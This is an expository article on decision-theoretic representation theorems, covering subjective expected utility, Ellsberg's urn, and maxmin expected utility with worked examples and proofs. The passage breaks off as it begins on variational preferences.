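# Which axioms let choices reveal a system's objective and beliefs

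## States, acts and what a representation theorem says

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, among options whose results are uncertain. Much of it rests on representation theorems. Each theorem starts from conditions on choices, called axioms, and shows that an agent whose choices meet them ranks its options exactly as some formula does. In the classical case, the formula is expected utility. It assigns each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome is, and averages these utilities, weighting each by the outcome's probability. An observer who trusts the axioms can then infer the utilities and probabilities from the agent's choices, and interpret the utilities as its objective and the probabilities as its beliefs. The agent can be a person, a firm, a computer program or anything else that makes choices.

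In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed measuring a belief by how far someone will act on it, particularly by the odds they will accept in a bet. Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same view in Italy. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility for gambles with known probabilities, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage combined the two approaches by deriving both utility and probability from choices alone. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, tell this history with great admiration for Savage, then survey the many situations in which they think his conclusion is wrong.

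### A trader and the weather

In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published the version that most later theories build on. Suppose a market trader must decide tonight what to sell tomorrow and is unsure only about the weather, so there are two *states*, rain and dry. A state is a complete description of whatever the agent is uncertain about, and exactly one state is true. The *outcomes* are the day's takings, from 0 to 100 dollars. A *lottery* is a gamble over outcomes with known probabilities, such as a fair coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing. A sure amount counts as a lottery with one prize. An *act* is an option that yields some lottery in each state.

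Suppose a stock of umbrellas sells out for 100 dollars if it rains. If the day is dry, a wholesaler will toss a fair coin and buy the whole stock for 100 dollars if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the wholesaler will buy nothing. A stock of ice cream brings in 100 dollars on a dry day and nothing in the rain. The table gives the chance of earning the 100 dollars.

| Act | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
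| Umbrellas | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 1 |
| Half-half mixture of the two | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| A coin toss, whatever the weather | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row is a *constant act*, which yields the same lottery in every state. The third row is a *mixture*. In each state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives f's lottery with probability α and g's lottery with probability 1 − α. The lecture notes *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025), from the University of Pittsburgh, use a standard example in which horses run a race and then a roulette wheel spins. Each bettor has a personal opinion about the race, but everybody agrees on the wheel's odds. Mixing acts changes only the roulette part.

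The *certainty equivalent* of an act is the sure outcome that the agent finds exactly as good as the act. If the trader is indifferent between selling umbrellas and getting 49 dollars for certain, then 49 dollars is the certainty equivalent of selling umbrellas.

Suppose for now that expected utility describes the trader's ranking, and that an observer wants to measure the trader's utilities. The observer sets the utility of 0 dollars at 0 and that of 100 dollars at 1, which only fixes the zero and unit of the scale, as on a thermometer. The observer then offers a choice between 36 dollars for sure and a lottery that pays 100 dollars with some probability and otherwise nothing, and raises that probability until the trader is indifferent. If this happens at 60%, then 36 dollars has utility 0.6. Repeating this for other amounts gives the whole utility function, without any bets on the weather.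 Suppose it is u(x) = √(x/100).

To find the trader's beliefs, the observer offers a choice between a bet that pays 100 dollars if it rains and, again, lotteries with a known chance of 100 dollars. The trader is indifferent when the known chance is 40%, so the trader's probability of rain is 0.4. Selling umbrellas therefore has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, equivalent to a sure 49 dollars. Selling ice cream has an expected utility of 0.6, equivalent to a sure 36 dollars, so the trader sells umbrellas.

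### The axioms and the theorem

That procedure assumed what a representation theorem has to prove. f ≿ g means that the agent finds act f at least as good as act g, f ≻ g that it finds f strictly better, and f ∼ g that it finds them equally good. f(s) is the lottery that f yields in state s, and the agent ranks two lotteries as it ranks the constant acts that yield them in every state. A *representation* is a formula V that ranks acts as the agent does, so that V(f) ≥ V(g) if and only if f ≿ g. Gilboa and Marinacci give the axioms in the following form.

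1. *Weak order.* For any two acts, f ≿ g or g ≿ f (completeness), and if f ≿ g and g ≿ h then f ≿ h (transitivity).
2. *Monotonicity.* If f(s) ≿ g(s) in every state s, then f ≿ g.
3. *Independence.* If f ≻ g, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h, for every act h and every α strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing both acts with the same third act never changes their ranking.
4. *Continuity.* If f ≻ g ≻ h, there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h. So no act is so good, or so bad, that a small enough chance of it always decides the matter.
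5. *Nondegeneracy.* There is at least one pair with f ≻ g.

The theorem: an agent's ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a non-constant utility function u on outcomes and a probability P on states such that the agent ranks acts by

V(f) = Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery f(s). This is *subjective expected utility*. Moreover, P is unique, and u is unique up to scale and zero point: any other utility that works has the form a·u + b, with a positive. The choices *identify* the probability and, apart from the units, the utility. A holiday example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how little the units matter. Someone who is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam gives Bangkok utility 3/4 on a scale from 0 (Amsterdam) to 1 (Cardiff),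 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Both numbers put Bangkok three quarters of the way up.

The "only if" half means that if an agent's choices violate any axiom even once, no combination of utility and probability will reproduce them by this formula.

The proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem twice. For constant acts, weak order, independence and continuity are the conditions of their theorem, so it supplies u. Each act then becomes a list of utilities, one per state, such as (1, 0.5) for umbrellas and (0, 1) for ice cream. Monotonicity implies that nothing else about an act affects its ranking. Independence, now applied to all acts, makes the ranking of these lists linear, so the value of a list is a weighted sum of its entries. Monotonicity keeps the weights from being negative, nondegeneracy keeps them from all being zero, and dividing them by their total turns them into probabilities.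 With two states, the indifference curves are parallel straight lines whose slope gives the odds of rain. For this trader, 3 extra units of utility in the rain exactly make up for 2 units lost in the dry, so the trader's probability of rain is 0.4.

Monotonicity implicitly assumes that a lottery that is better when it rains is also better when it is dry. The Pittsburgh notes state this as a separate axiom and show that without it the utility of an outcome may depend on the state, in which case choices no longer determine a unique probability.

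### Savage's version

Savage's acts yield an outcome in each state, with no lotteries and no probabilities given in advance. His counterpart to independence is the *sure-thing principle*. Take any event E, meaning a set of states, and let fEh be the act that agrees with f if E occurs and with h if it does not. The principle is that

fEh ≿ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≿ gEh′.

On each side, the two acts have the same consequences outside E. Changing those consequences from h to h′ must not reverse the ranking.

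Savage defined likelihood through bets. Event E is at least as likely as E′ if the agent finds it at least as good to stake a prize on E as on E′. His axioms ensure that exactly one assignment of probabilities matches this ordering. These probabilities turn each act into a lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then supplies the utilities. The axioms require a very rich set of states, because every event with positive probability must split into parts of any smaller probability. Two kinds of weather don't allow this, so someone would have to add, say, an endless series of coin tosses to the description of tomorrow.

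Anscombe and Aumann avoid this by assuming a coin with known probabilities. Gilboa and Marinacci report that many theorists find this less satisfying, since the theory then takes some probabilities as given. Anscombe and Aumann themselves saw it as an advantage, because they thought people learn to think in subjective probabilities only after they have learned objective ones.

### Existence, uniqueness and interpretation

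If a trader's choices satisfy the axioms, the theorem shows that a representation of them exists and that its parts are unique among representations of the stated form. It does not show that those parts describe anything inside the trader. Even if the representation assigns rain a probability of 0.4, the theorem alone does not establish that the trader believes rain has that probability.

A rival representation of the trader's choices illustrates the restriction to one form. It replaces each probability p with the number c = 9p + 1, so rain gets 4.6 and dry gets 6.4. These numbers are not probabilities, even on a stretched scale, because they add up to 11 while "rain or dry" gets 10. The formula is also different. In each state, it multiplies the utility by c and subtracts the utility, then it adds up the results across states. Umbrellas come to (4.6 − 1) + (3.2 − 0.5) = 6.3 and ice cream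 to 0 + (6.4 − 1) = 5.4. These are exactly nine times the old values, 0.7 and 0.6, and the same holds for every other act, so the two formulas agree on every choice the trader could make.

The construction comes from Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), which argues that being representable as having probabilistic beliefs is not the same as having them. Elliott's draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* adds four more rival representations. One multiplies all the probabilities by ten, which few people would call a different state of mind. At the other extreme, a rival that lets utility vary with the state can represent the same choices with a probability that orders events quite differently.

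How much this matters depends on what one takes a belief to be. For constructivists, as Elliott calls them, a probability only summarises a pattern of preferences, so all the formulas are equivalent. Realists hold that beliefs exist independently and help to cause the preferences, so they have to say which differences between the formulas are real. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, notes that the theorems don't show that the constructed probability must match the agent's degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, had already criticised the assumption that it does. The usual reply, endorsed in the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, is an inference to the best explanation: if someone chooses as an expected-utility maximizer would, the likeliest reason is that they have the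 corresponding beliefs and desires. This may well be right for many people, but the argument for it has to rest on something other than their choices, because the rival formulas are constructed to fit those choices equally well.

### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

A representation can also fail to exist, even when the chooser seems sensible. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. The table shows what four bets pay, in dollars.

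| Bet on | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". If they rank bets by expected utility and prefer 100 dollars to nothing, the first preference implies that P(red) > P(black). The second implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red). No probabilities satisfy both inequalities, and changing the utility function doesn't help. In Savage's framework, these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets now pay 100 dollars instead of 0 on yellow, so the principle requires the ranking to stay the same, but most people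 reverse it.

The same choices also violate independence. An equal mixture of the bets on red and yellow gives a half chance of 100 dollars if the ball is red or yellow, and nothing if it is black. An equal mixture of the bet on "red or yellow" and a sure payment of nothing is exactly the same act. Likewise, mixing black with yellow gives the same act as mixing "black or yellow" with nothing. Independence applied to the first preference therefore ranks the red-and-yellow mixture above the black-and-yellow mixture, while independence applied to the second preference ranks it below. These rankings contradict each other, so independence must fail in at least one of the two cases.

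The first application of independence, which mixes each bet with yellow, seems to be the doubtful one, because it changes which bet has known odds. Red wins with a known chance of 1/3, and black with a chance anywhere from 0 to 2/3. After each is mixed with yellow, the black mixture has a known chance of 1/3, because black and yellow together make up exactly 60 balls, and the red mixture has a chance anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2. Yellow hedges black but makes the chance of winning on red uncertain. Someone who likes to know the odds therefore has good reason to prefer red before the mixing and the black mixture after it. The second application looks harmless, because mixing with an act that certainly pays nothing halves every chance without changing which odds are known. This is why later theories for cautious agents keep independence for mixtures with constant acts and drop it for other mixtures.

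Ellsberg called this kind of uncertainty *ambiguity*. The agent attaches no single probability to the events, whereas under *risk* the probabilities are known. He tried the bets on some leading theorists and then had them reconsider. Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Jacob Marschak violated them "cheerfully", and others did so with regret. Savage was among those who, after reflection, stuck to choices that violated the axioms. Ellsberg also noticed a smaller group with the opposite preferences, for black over red and for "red or yellow" over "black or yellow". Their choices rule out a single probability too.

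The majority are not simply looking at the worst prize either. All four bets have the same worst prize and the same best prize, so a rule that considered only those would leave the chooser indifferent. Ellsberg insisted that the behaviour was "deliberate and orderly" and that a definite rule could describe it. An observer faced with such choices should conclude only that subjective expected utility is the wrong model, since there may still be an objective and beliefs to recover in another form.

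### Why the theorems need every pairwise choice

An observer who had seen only the first choice, red over black, would not have found this out. That choice fits expected utility, so the observer would have concluded that P(red) > P(black). Ellsberg makes the same point about a coin. Someone who is indifferent between betting on heads and on tails may think them equally likely, or may look only at the worst prize, which is the same for both bets. An observer would need to see further choices to distinguish these two cases.

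So the theorems take as given the whole relation ≿, including how it ranks every pair of acts. The independence axiom, for example, covers every third act h and every proportion α. Even with the trader's two states, only two prizes, and chances of winning in each state limited to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, there are 121 acts and 7,260 pairs to compare. The full set of acts is infinite and includes many that no market will ever offer.

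Uniqueness also depends on this abundance. The trader's probability of 0.4 came from an exact point of indifference. If the observer knows only that the trader prefers the bet on rain to a 35% lottery, and a 45% lottery to the bet on rain, the probability could be anything between 0.35 and 0.45. A finite record of choices generally yields only a range.

The relation ≿ involves two further idealizations. The first is completeness. If "prefers" just means "would choose", completeness holds automatically whenever the agent has to choose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. But a forced choice looks the same whether the agent likes one option better, is indifferent, or cannot compare the two. The second is that the agent considers each pair separately. In a companion experiment with one urn of known composition and one of unknown composition, Ellsberg never let people choose both the colour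 and the urn freely, and did not show them the full list of bets in advance. Someone free to choose both could pick the colour by tossing a coin, which would give them an exact half chance of winning with the unknown urn. Their choices would then no longer show how they regard a bet on one particular colour.

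## Maxmin expected utility and its certainty-independence axiom

In the early 1980s the economist David Schmeidler considered two coins. One had landed heads in about half of many tosses, and nobody had ever tossed the other. By symmetry, a person might give heads a probability of 1/2 for either coin, but would trust that number far more for the tested coin and might well prefer to bet on it. Subjective expected utility rules out this preference, because equal probabilities make the two bets equally good. According to *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* (Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2022), Schmeidler thought that even a perfectly rational agent should give less weight to a probability based on almost no information than to a well-supported one, and this motivated him more than explaining experiments did.

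Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* published in 1989, describe an agent that has too little information to settle on one probability distribution and so considers a whole set of them. The agent works out an act's expected utility under each distribution in the set and ranks acts by the lowest result:

V(f) = min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s)).

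This is *maxmin expected utility*, so called because the agent maximizes a minimum. The *prior set* C is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and closed, meaning it includes its boundary. If C has only one member, the formula reduces to subjective expected utility. If C contains every distribution over the states, each act is judged only by its worst state. The formula also reproduces the choices of Ellsberg's majority when C is chosen to fit the urn.

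### An untested coin

Let A be the event that the untested coin lands heads on its first toss. Suppose an agent with utility u(x) = x is indifferent between a sure 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise. It is also indifferent between a sure 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if A does not occur and 0 otherwise.

No single probability fits both values, since P(A) and P(not-A) would add up to only 0.8. In a maxmin representation, the first value means the lowest P(A) in C is 0.4. The second means the lowest P(not-A) is 0.4, so the highest P(A) is 0.6. Across the priors in C, P(A) therefore takes every value from 0.4 to 0.6.

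| Act | Utility on A | Utility on not-A | Value | Worst P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bet on not-A | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Equal mixture of the two bets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no difference |
| Equal mixture of the bet on A and a sure 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The agent can get the mixture in the third row by tossing a fair, well-tested coin to decide which side of the untested coin to bet on. Its chance of winning is then one half however the untested coin is weighted, so the mixture is worth 0.5, although each bet alone is worth only 0.4.

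### Hedging and the six axioms

Full independence rules this out, just as it ruled out the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn. The agent is indifferent between the bet on A and the bet on not-A, so independence requires it to stay indifferent when each is mixed equally with the bet on not-A. But mixing the bet on not-A with itself leaves its value at 0.4, while mixing the bet on A with the bet on not-A gives a value of 0.5. Gilboa and Marinacci attribute the problem to the fact that a bet can hedge the other bet but not itself.

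A constant act has no ups and downs with which to offset those of another act. Mixing with it shrinks the stakes and shifts the overall level, and does both equally for the two acts under comparison. Gilboa and Marinacci liken this to changing the unit of measurement. Gilboa and Schmeidler add a psychological argument, that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary one and so are less likely to reverse their preference. Four of their six axioms are the same as Anscombe and Aumann's: weak order, monotonicity, continuity and nondegeneracy. The other two take the place of independence:

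- *Certainty independence.* Mixing two acts with the same constant act never changes their ranking. If h is constant and α lies strictly between 0 and 1, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h exactly when f ≻ g.
- *Uncertainty aversion.* If f ∼ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≿ f for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

An agent's ranking of acts satisfies weak order, monotonicity, continuity, certainty independence and uncertainty aversion if and only if there are a utility function u and a nonempty, closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the agent ranks acts by the maxmin formula. The utility function is unique up to scale and zero point. The set C is unique if and only if the ranking also satisfies nondegeneracy. Without nondegeneracy, the agent is indifferent between all acts, so a constant u fits its choices with any C.

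Full independence implies both certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, so every agent that satisfies Anscombe and Aumann's axioms also satisfies these two. The set C contains only one distribution exactly when f ∼ g always implies ½f + ½g ∼ g, meaning that the agent never gains by mixing acts it ranks equally. One strict gain from mixing, such as the step from 0.4 to 0.5, therefore shows that C has more than one member.

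Uncertainty aversion makes the agent a pessimist. If we replace it with the assumption that mixing two equally good acts never improves on them, and keep the other axioms, the agent ranks acts by their highest expected utility over C, as *A Characterization of Risk-Neutral and Ambiguity-Averse Behavior* (Gerasimou, 2015) points out. Certainty independence allows either pessimism or optimism, but it requires the attitude to be the same at all stakes and all levels of wealth, measured in utility. For example, if a bet of 1 on the untested coin is worth 0.4, a bet of 1,000 must be worth 400.

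### Building the prior set from choices

The proof shows how an observer with unlimited access to the agent's choices could construct u and then C.

Among constant acts, certainty independence is the same as independence, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility function u. By monotonicity, any act f is no better than the best lottery it can yield and no worse than the worst. Continuity then guarantees that some mixture of those two lotteries is exactly as good as f. This mixture is a constant act, so u gives its utility, which serves as the value of f.

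As in Anscombe and Aumann's theorem, monotonicity makes the value of an act depend only on its *profile*, the list of utilities it yields across the states. The function I maps each profile to its value. For the coin, I(1, 0) = I(0, 1) = 0.4.

Certainty independence gives this function two properties. For every profile b, every positive number α and every constant k,

I(αb) = α · I(b) and I(b + k) = I(b) + k.

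To prove the scaling property for α below 1, take an act g with profile b, a constant act y that is as good as g, and a constant act z with utility 0. Mix g and y each with z, giving z the weight 1 − α. By certainty independence, the two mixtures are equally good. The mixture with g has profile αb, and the mixture with y has utility α · I(b) in every state, so I(αb) = α · I(b). For α above 1, apply this result to the profile αb with the factor 1/α. To prove the shifting property, take an act with profile 2b and a constant act that is as good, which has utility 2I(b) by the scaling property. Mix each equally with a constant act of utility 2k. The mixtures are again equally good, and one has profile b + k while the other has utility I(b) + k in every state, so I(b + k) = I(b) + k.

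With two states, every profile is a constant plus a scaled bet on one of them. The profile (10, 5), for example, is 5 plus five times the bet on A, so by certainty independence it is worth 5 + 5 × 0.4 = 7. The two observed values of 0.4 therefore determine how the agent ranks every act that depends on the coin. Uncertainty aversion adds only that the two values cannot sum to more than 1.

With more states there are many profiles that no combination of a constant and a single bet can produce, so the proof needs uncertainty aversion in a more general form. It makes I *superadditive*: for any profiles a and b,

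I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b).

When a and b are equally good, uncertainty aversion gives I(½a + ½b) ≥ I(a), and doubling both sides gives I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b). If a is better, adding k = I(a) − I(b) to b in every state makes it exactly as good as a, so the inequality holds for a and the raised profile. By the shifting property, k can then be subtracted from both sides, which gives the inequality for a and b. In the coin example, I(1, 1) = 1, which is greater than 0.4 + 0.4.

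The next step turns I into a set of priors. Choose a profile b with a positive value, and draw the line segment from the constant profile 1 to the profile b/I(b). Both ends are worth exactly 1. So is every point between them, because such a point is a scaled copy of b plus a constant. Now compare two regions:

- the upper region contains every profile worth more than 1;
- the lower region contains every profile that is, in every state, no higher than some point on the segment.

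By monotonicity, nothing in the lower region is worth more than 1, so the regions do not overlap. Superadditivity makes the upper region convex, and the lower region is convex by construction. The separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, then provides a flat boundary between them. The boundary consists of all profiles a that satisfy

Σₛ P(s) · a(s) = 1

for some list of weights P. The weights cannot be negative, because the lower region extends downwards without limit in every direction. They add up to 1, because the boundary passes through the constant profile 1. They are therefore probabilities. Under P, the expected utility of b is exactly I(b), and no profile has an expected utility below its value.

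For the bet on A, the segment runs from (1, 1) to (2.5, 0), and the boundary is 0.4x + 0.6y = 1, where x is the utility on A and y the utility on not-A. For the bet on not-A, the segment runs from (1, 1) to (0, 2.5), and the boundary is 0.6x + 0.4y = 1. The coefficients on x give the two extreme priors, P(A) = 0.4 and P(A) = 0.6. An expected-utility maximizer has straight indifference curves, but this agent's curve has a kink at (1, 1), where the two lines meet.

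Applying the construction to each profile with a positive value gives a collection of distributions, and C is the smallest closed convex set containing them. For each profile, expected utility is at least the value I assigns under every distribution in C and equals it under at least one, so I is the minimum of expected utility over C. Profiles with zero or negative value are handled by first adding a constant that makes their value positive.

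A second separation argument shows that C is unique. Suppose two different closed convex sets, C₁ and C₂, both represented the agent. One of them, say C₁, would contain a distribution P that the other lacked. Since C₂ is closed and convex, a flat boundary separates P from it, so some act has a lower expected utility under P than under any member of C₂. The formula with C₁ would then give that act a lower value than the formula with C₂. But the agent is indifferent between the act and some constant act, and both formulas give a constant act the same value, whatever the priors. Both formulas would therefore have to give the original act that same value, which is a contradiction.

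### Why bets on events are not enough

Two bets were enough to recover the whole prior set in the coin example, but with three states, an observer who offers only bets on events can get the prior set badly wrong.

Each distribution below lists the probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 in order. One agent's prior set is the triangle with corners (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). Another agent's prior set is the hexagon whose corners are all six orderings of the same three numbers. Both agents value a bet of 1 on any single state at 1/6, and a bet of 1 on any two states at 1/2. Changing the two prizes doesn't distinguish the agents either, because the value of an act with only two possible utilities depends on the prior set only through the lowest and highest probabilities of one event.

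Both agents now consider an act that yields utilities (1, 0, 2). Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so its minimum always occurs at a corner.

| Corner | Belongs to | Expected utility of (1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | both | 5/6 |
| (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) | both | 5/6 |
| (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) | both | 4/3 |
| (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) | hexagon only | 7/6 |
| (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | hexagon only | 7/6 |
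| (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) | hexagon only | 2/3 |

The act (1, 0, 2) is worth 5/6 to the agent with the triangle and 2/3 to the agent with the hexagon. If the alternative is a sure 3/4, the first agent takes the act and the second takes the sure thing. They choose differently because the hexagon's corner (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) lies outside the triangle, which is an example of the second separation.

Hedging explains the gap. The act (1, 0, 2) is the sum of a bet on "state 1 or 3" and a bet on state 3. In the hexagon, the distribution (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) is the worst one for both bets, so combining them provides no hedge, and the act's minimum expected value is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. In the triangle, the worst distribution for "state 1 or 3" is (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), and the worst for state 3 is (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). No single distribution is worst for both, so each bet partly hedges the other.

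Schmeidler's earlier theory fits the hexagon agent but not the triangle agent. It represents beliefs by one number for each event. These numbers need not add up like probabilities, and bets on events reveal all of them. Its independence axiom applies only to acts that never rank two states in opposite orders, because Schmeidler thought such acts could not hedge each other. The bets on "state 1 or 3" and on state 3 are such acts, yet the triangle agent gains from mixing them. Certainty independence permits this because neither bet is constant. Gilboa and Schmeidler remark that it is not hard to construct a set of priors smaller than the largest one compatible with the values of bets. The triangle is such a set, so an observer who saw only bets on events and assumed the earlier theory would attribute the hexagon to both agents.

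Ordinary information can have the same effect. Gilboa and Marinacci imagine an agent who knows only that, if state 1 does not occur, state 2 has a probability of at least 2/3. State 2 is therefore at least twice as likely as state 3. Bets on events reveal only that state 3 has a probability of at most 1/3, because any event that doesn't contain both state 1 and state 2 can have a probability of 0. An act that yields 2 in state 1, 3 in state 2 and 0 in state 3 reveals the rest of what the agent knows. It is worth 2 to this agent, but would be worth 4/3 if the agent knew only that state 3 has a probability of at most 1/3.

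How many acts the observer needs depends on the shape of C. An act's certainty equivalent confines C to one side of a flat boundary. For the triangle, the acts (1, 0, 2), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1), each worth 5/6, give the three sides. The bets on single states, each worth 1/6, show that C includes all three corners, so six exact values suffice. But if the agent has one distribution in mind and allows for a small error in every direction, C may be a disc, which no finite number of straight boundaries can determine exactly.

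### What the choices leave hidden

Suppose the untested coin came from one of two machines, one making coins that land heads 40% of the time and the other making coins that land heads 60% of the time. The agent knows this but has no idea which machine made the coin, so it is certain that the coin is not fair. If it evaluates each bet by its expected utility under the worse of the two machines, it makes the same choices as a maxmin agent that considers every P(A) between 0.4 and 0.6 possible. This is because a bet's expected utility is linear in P(A), so its minimum over that range is always at 0.4 or 0.6.

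In general, replacing a set of priors by its *closed convex hull*, the smallest closed convex set that contains it, leaves the lowest expected utility of every act unchanged. This assumes that an agent whose set has no lowest value uses the limit that the values approach. The theorem therefore shows only that C is unique among closed convex sets. An observer who recovers the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 cannot conclude that the agent thinks the coin could be fair. Nor can the observer tell from the shape of C whether its width reflects ignorance about the coin or caution in the face of a narrower range of possibilities.

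Like Anscombe and Aumann's single probability, C is unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Karni and colleagues retell an objection that Robert Aumann raised in a letter to Savage. A man's wife needs a dangerous operation, and he thinks she has an even chance of surviving it. Given a choice between winning 100 dollars if she survives and winning 100 dollars if a fair coin lands heads, he may prefer to bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to him without her. A maxmin representation with a single utility for 100 dollars would have to put the probability of her survival above one half in every prior. It would therefore attribute his choice to his beliefs, when the choice actually reflects how much he values money in each state.

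### Doing without given lotteries

The proof used lotteries at almost every step, to derive u and to define "halfway between" two acts. Both uses assume that the agent accepts the stated odds and maximizes expected utility whenever it knows the odds. Several researchers have asked whether an observer could do without lotteries and use only Savage's acts, which yield plain outcomes and involve no given probabilities.

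If utility is known to equal money, arithmetic can replace the lotteries. The halfway mixture of 0 and 10 dollars is then 5 dollars instead of a coin toss between them. Gerasimou proves the maxmin theorem for this case, which covers the running example. The axioms are close to Gilboa and Schmeidler's, but also require that multiplying all payoffs of two acts by the same positive number preserves their ranking. Gerasimou also strengthens monotonicity, so that raising the payoff in any one state always makes an act better. This ensures that no prior in C gives any state a probability of zero. Without it, C could contain every distribution, and the agent would then be indifferent between a sure 1 dollar and an act that pays 1 dollar in one state and 100 dollars in all the others.

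That approach assumes the utility function instead of recovering it. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000), in *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, recover both u and C when the outcomes form an interval of real numbers, such as all amounts of money between two limits. Their method uses the fact that a maxmin agent behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximizer when choosing among acts that pay one amount on an event A and an equal or larger amount on not-A. This is because the prior with the highest P(A) is the worst one for all of these acts. One of their axioms requires this behavior by imposing a form of independence within this class of acts.

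The observer can now measure utility using two fixed prizes, 1 dollar and 0 dollars. A is again the event that the untested coin lands heads, and its highest probability is 0.6. The agent initially gets 1 dollar on either side of the coin. The observer lowers the prize on A from 1 dollar to 0 dollars and finds the prize on not-A that makes up for the loss. If u(x) = x, that prize is 2.50 dollars, because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. The observer then repeats the procedure, starting from 1 dollar on A and 2.50 dollars on not-A, and the prize on not-A rises to 4 dollars. The amounts 1, 2.50 and 4 form a *standard sequence*, in which each step compensates for the same loss on A and so adds the same utility.

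An agent with the same priors but with u(x) = √x instead answers 6.25 dollars at the first step and 16 dollars at the second, so 6.25 dollars lies halfway between 1 dollar and 16 dollars in utility. The observer can tell the two agents apart, and can find the utility midpoint between outcomes, without mentioning any probabilities. A smaller initial loss on A makes the utility steps smaller, so the observer can measure utility more finely.

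Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues restate certainty independence and uncertainty aversion by counting steps along a standard sequence. In each state, a "mixture" of two acts is an outcome that lies the right fraction of the way along such a sequence. Their theorem has the same conclusions as Gilboa and Schmeidler's, with u unique up to scale and zero point and C unique. It holds for two or more states. Savage needed infinitely many states to measure probabilities finely enough, but here a continuous range of outcomes provides that precision.

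Measuring utility differences this way requires an event whose highest probability in C lies strictly between 0 and 1. If C contains every distribution, no such event exists. The agent then looks only at the worst prize, and no improvement on one event can compensate for a loss on another. Its choices reveal how it ranks the prizes but not the relative sizes of the utility differences between them. If the agent could also choose among lotteries with given probabilities, those choices would reveal the relative sizes.

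The companion paper *Maxmin expected utility through statewise combinations* (Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, 2000) obtains simpler axioms by using an event in place of a coin with known odds. To combine two acts, the observer replaces each state's outcome with the certainty equivalent of a bet that pays the first act's outcome in that state if the event occurs and the second act's outcome otherwise. This works only if all the priors in C give the event the same probability. The untested coin alone provides no such event, because the priors range from 0.4 to 0.6, but standard sequences can easily handle this case.

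Alon and Schmeidler (2014), in *Purely subjective Maxmin Expected Utility*, allow a wider range of outcomes. They require only a connected topological space, roughly a set of outcomes without gaps, which could contain bundles of goods or amounts of money. They do not assume that the agent maximizes expected utility under known odds. Unlike a standard sequence, which can be arbitrarily long, each of their axioms involves a limited number of acts and outcomes, so an observer could in principle check any single instance of an axiom with a few choices. Webb (2016), in *Purely subjective variational preferences*, reaches maxmin expected utility differently, replacing the lottery with a second stage of subjective uncertainty. *Maxmin expected utility in Savage's framework* (Borie, 2023) is a more recent paper in this line of work.

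The ruler method is hard to apply when the outcomes have gaps. If an agent can only pass or fail a test, or receive one of three indivisible prizes, usually no outcome exactly compensates for a given loss, and most acts have no certainty equivalent among the outcomes. An observer then has to add lotteries with agreed odds, or another quantity, such as money or waiting time, that can vary continuously alongside the prize.

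## Variational preferences and the cost of each prior

A maxmin agent always values a bet on the untested coin in proportion to the stake. But an agent could reasonably take a small bet on the coin at close to even odds and be much warier of a large one. In *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) weakened certainty independence to allow for this and found a formula for the resulting wider class of agents.

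In a maxmin representation, a prior either belongs to C and counts fully, or lies outside C and doesn't count at all. *Variational preferences* allow for degrees. Every probability distribution p over the states has a cost c(p), between zero and infinity, and the agent ranks acts by

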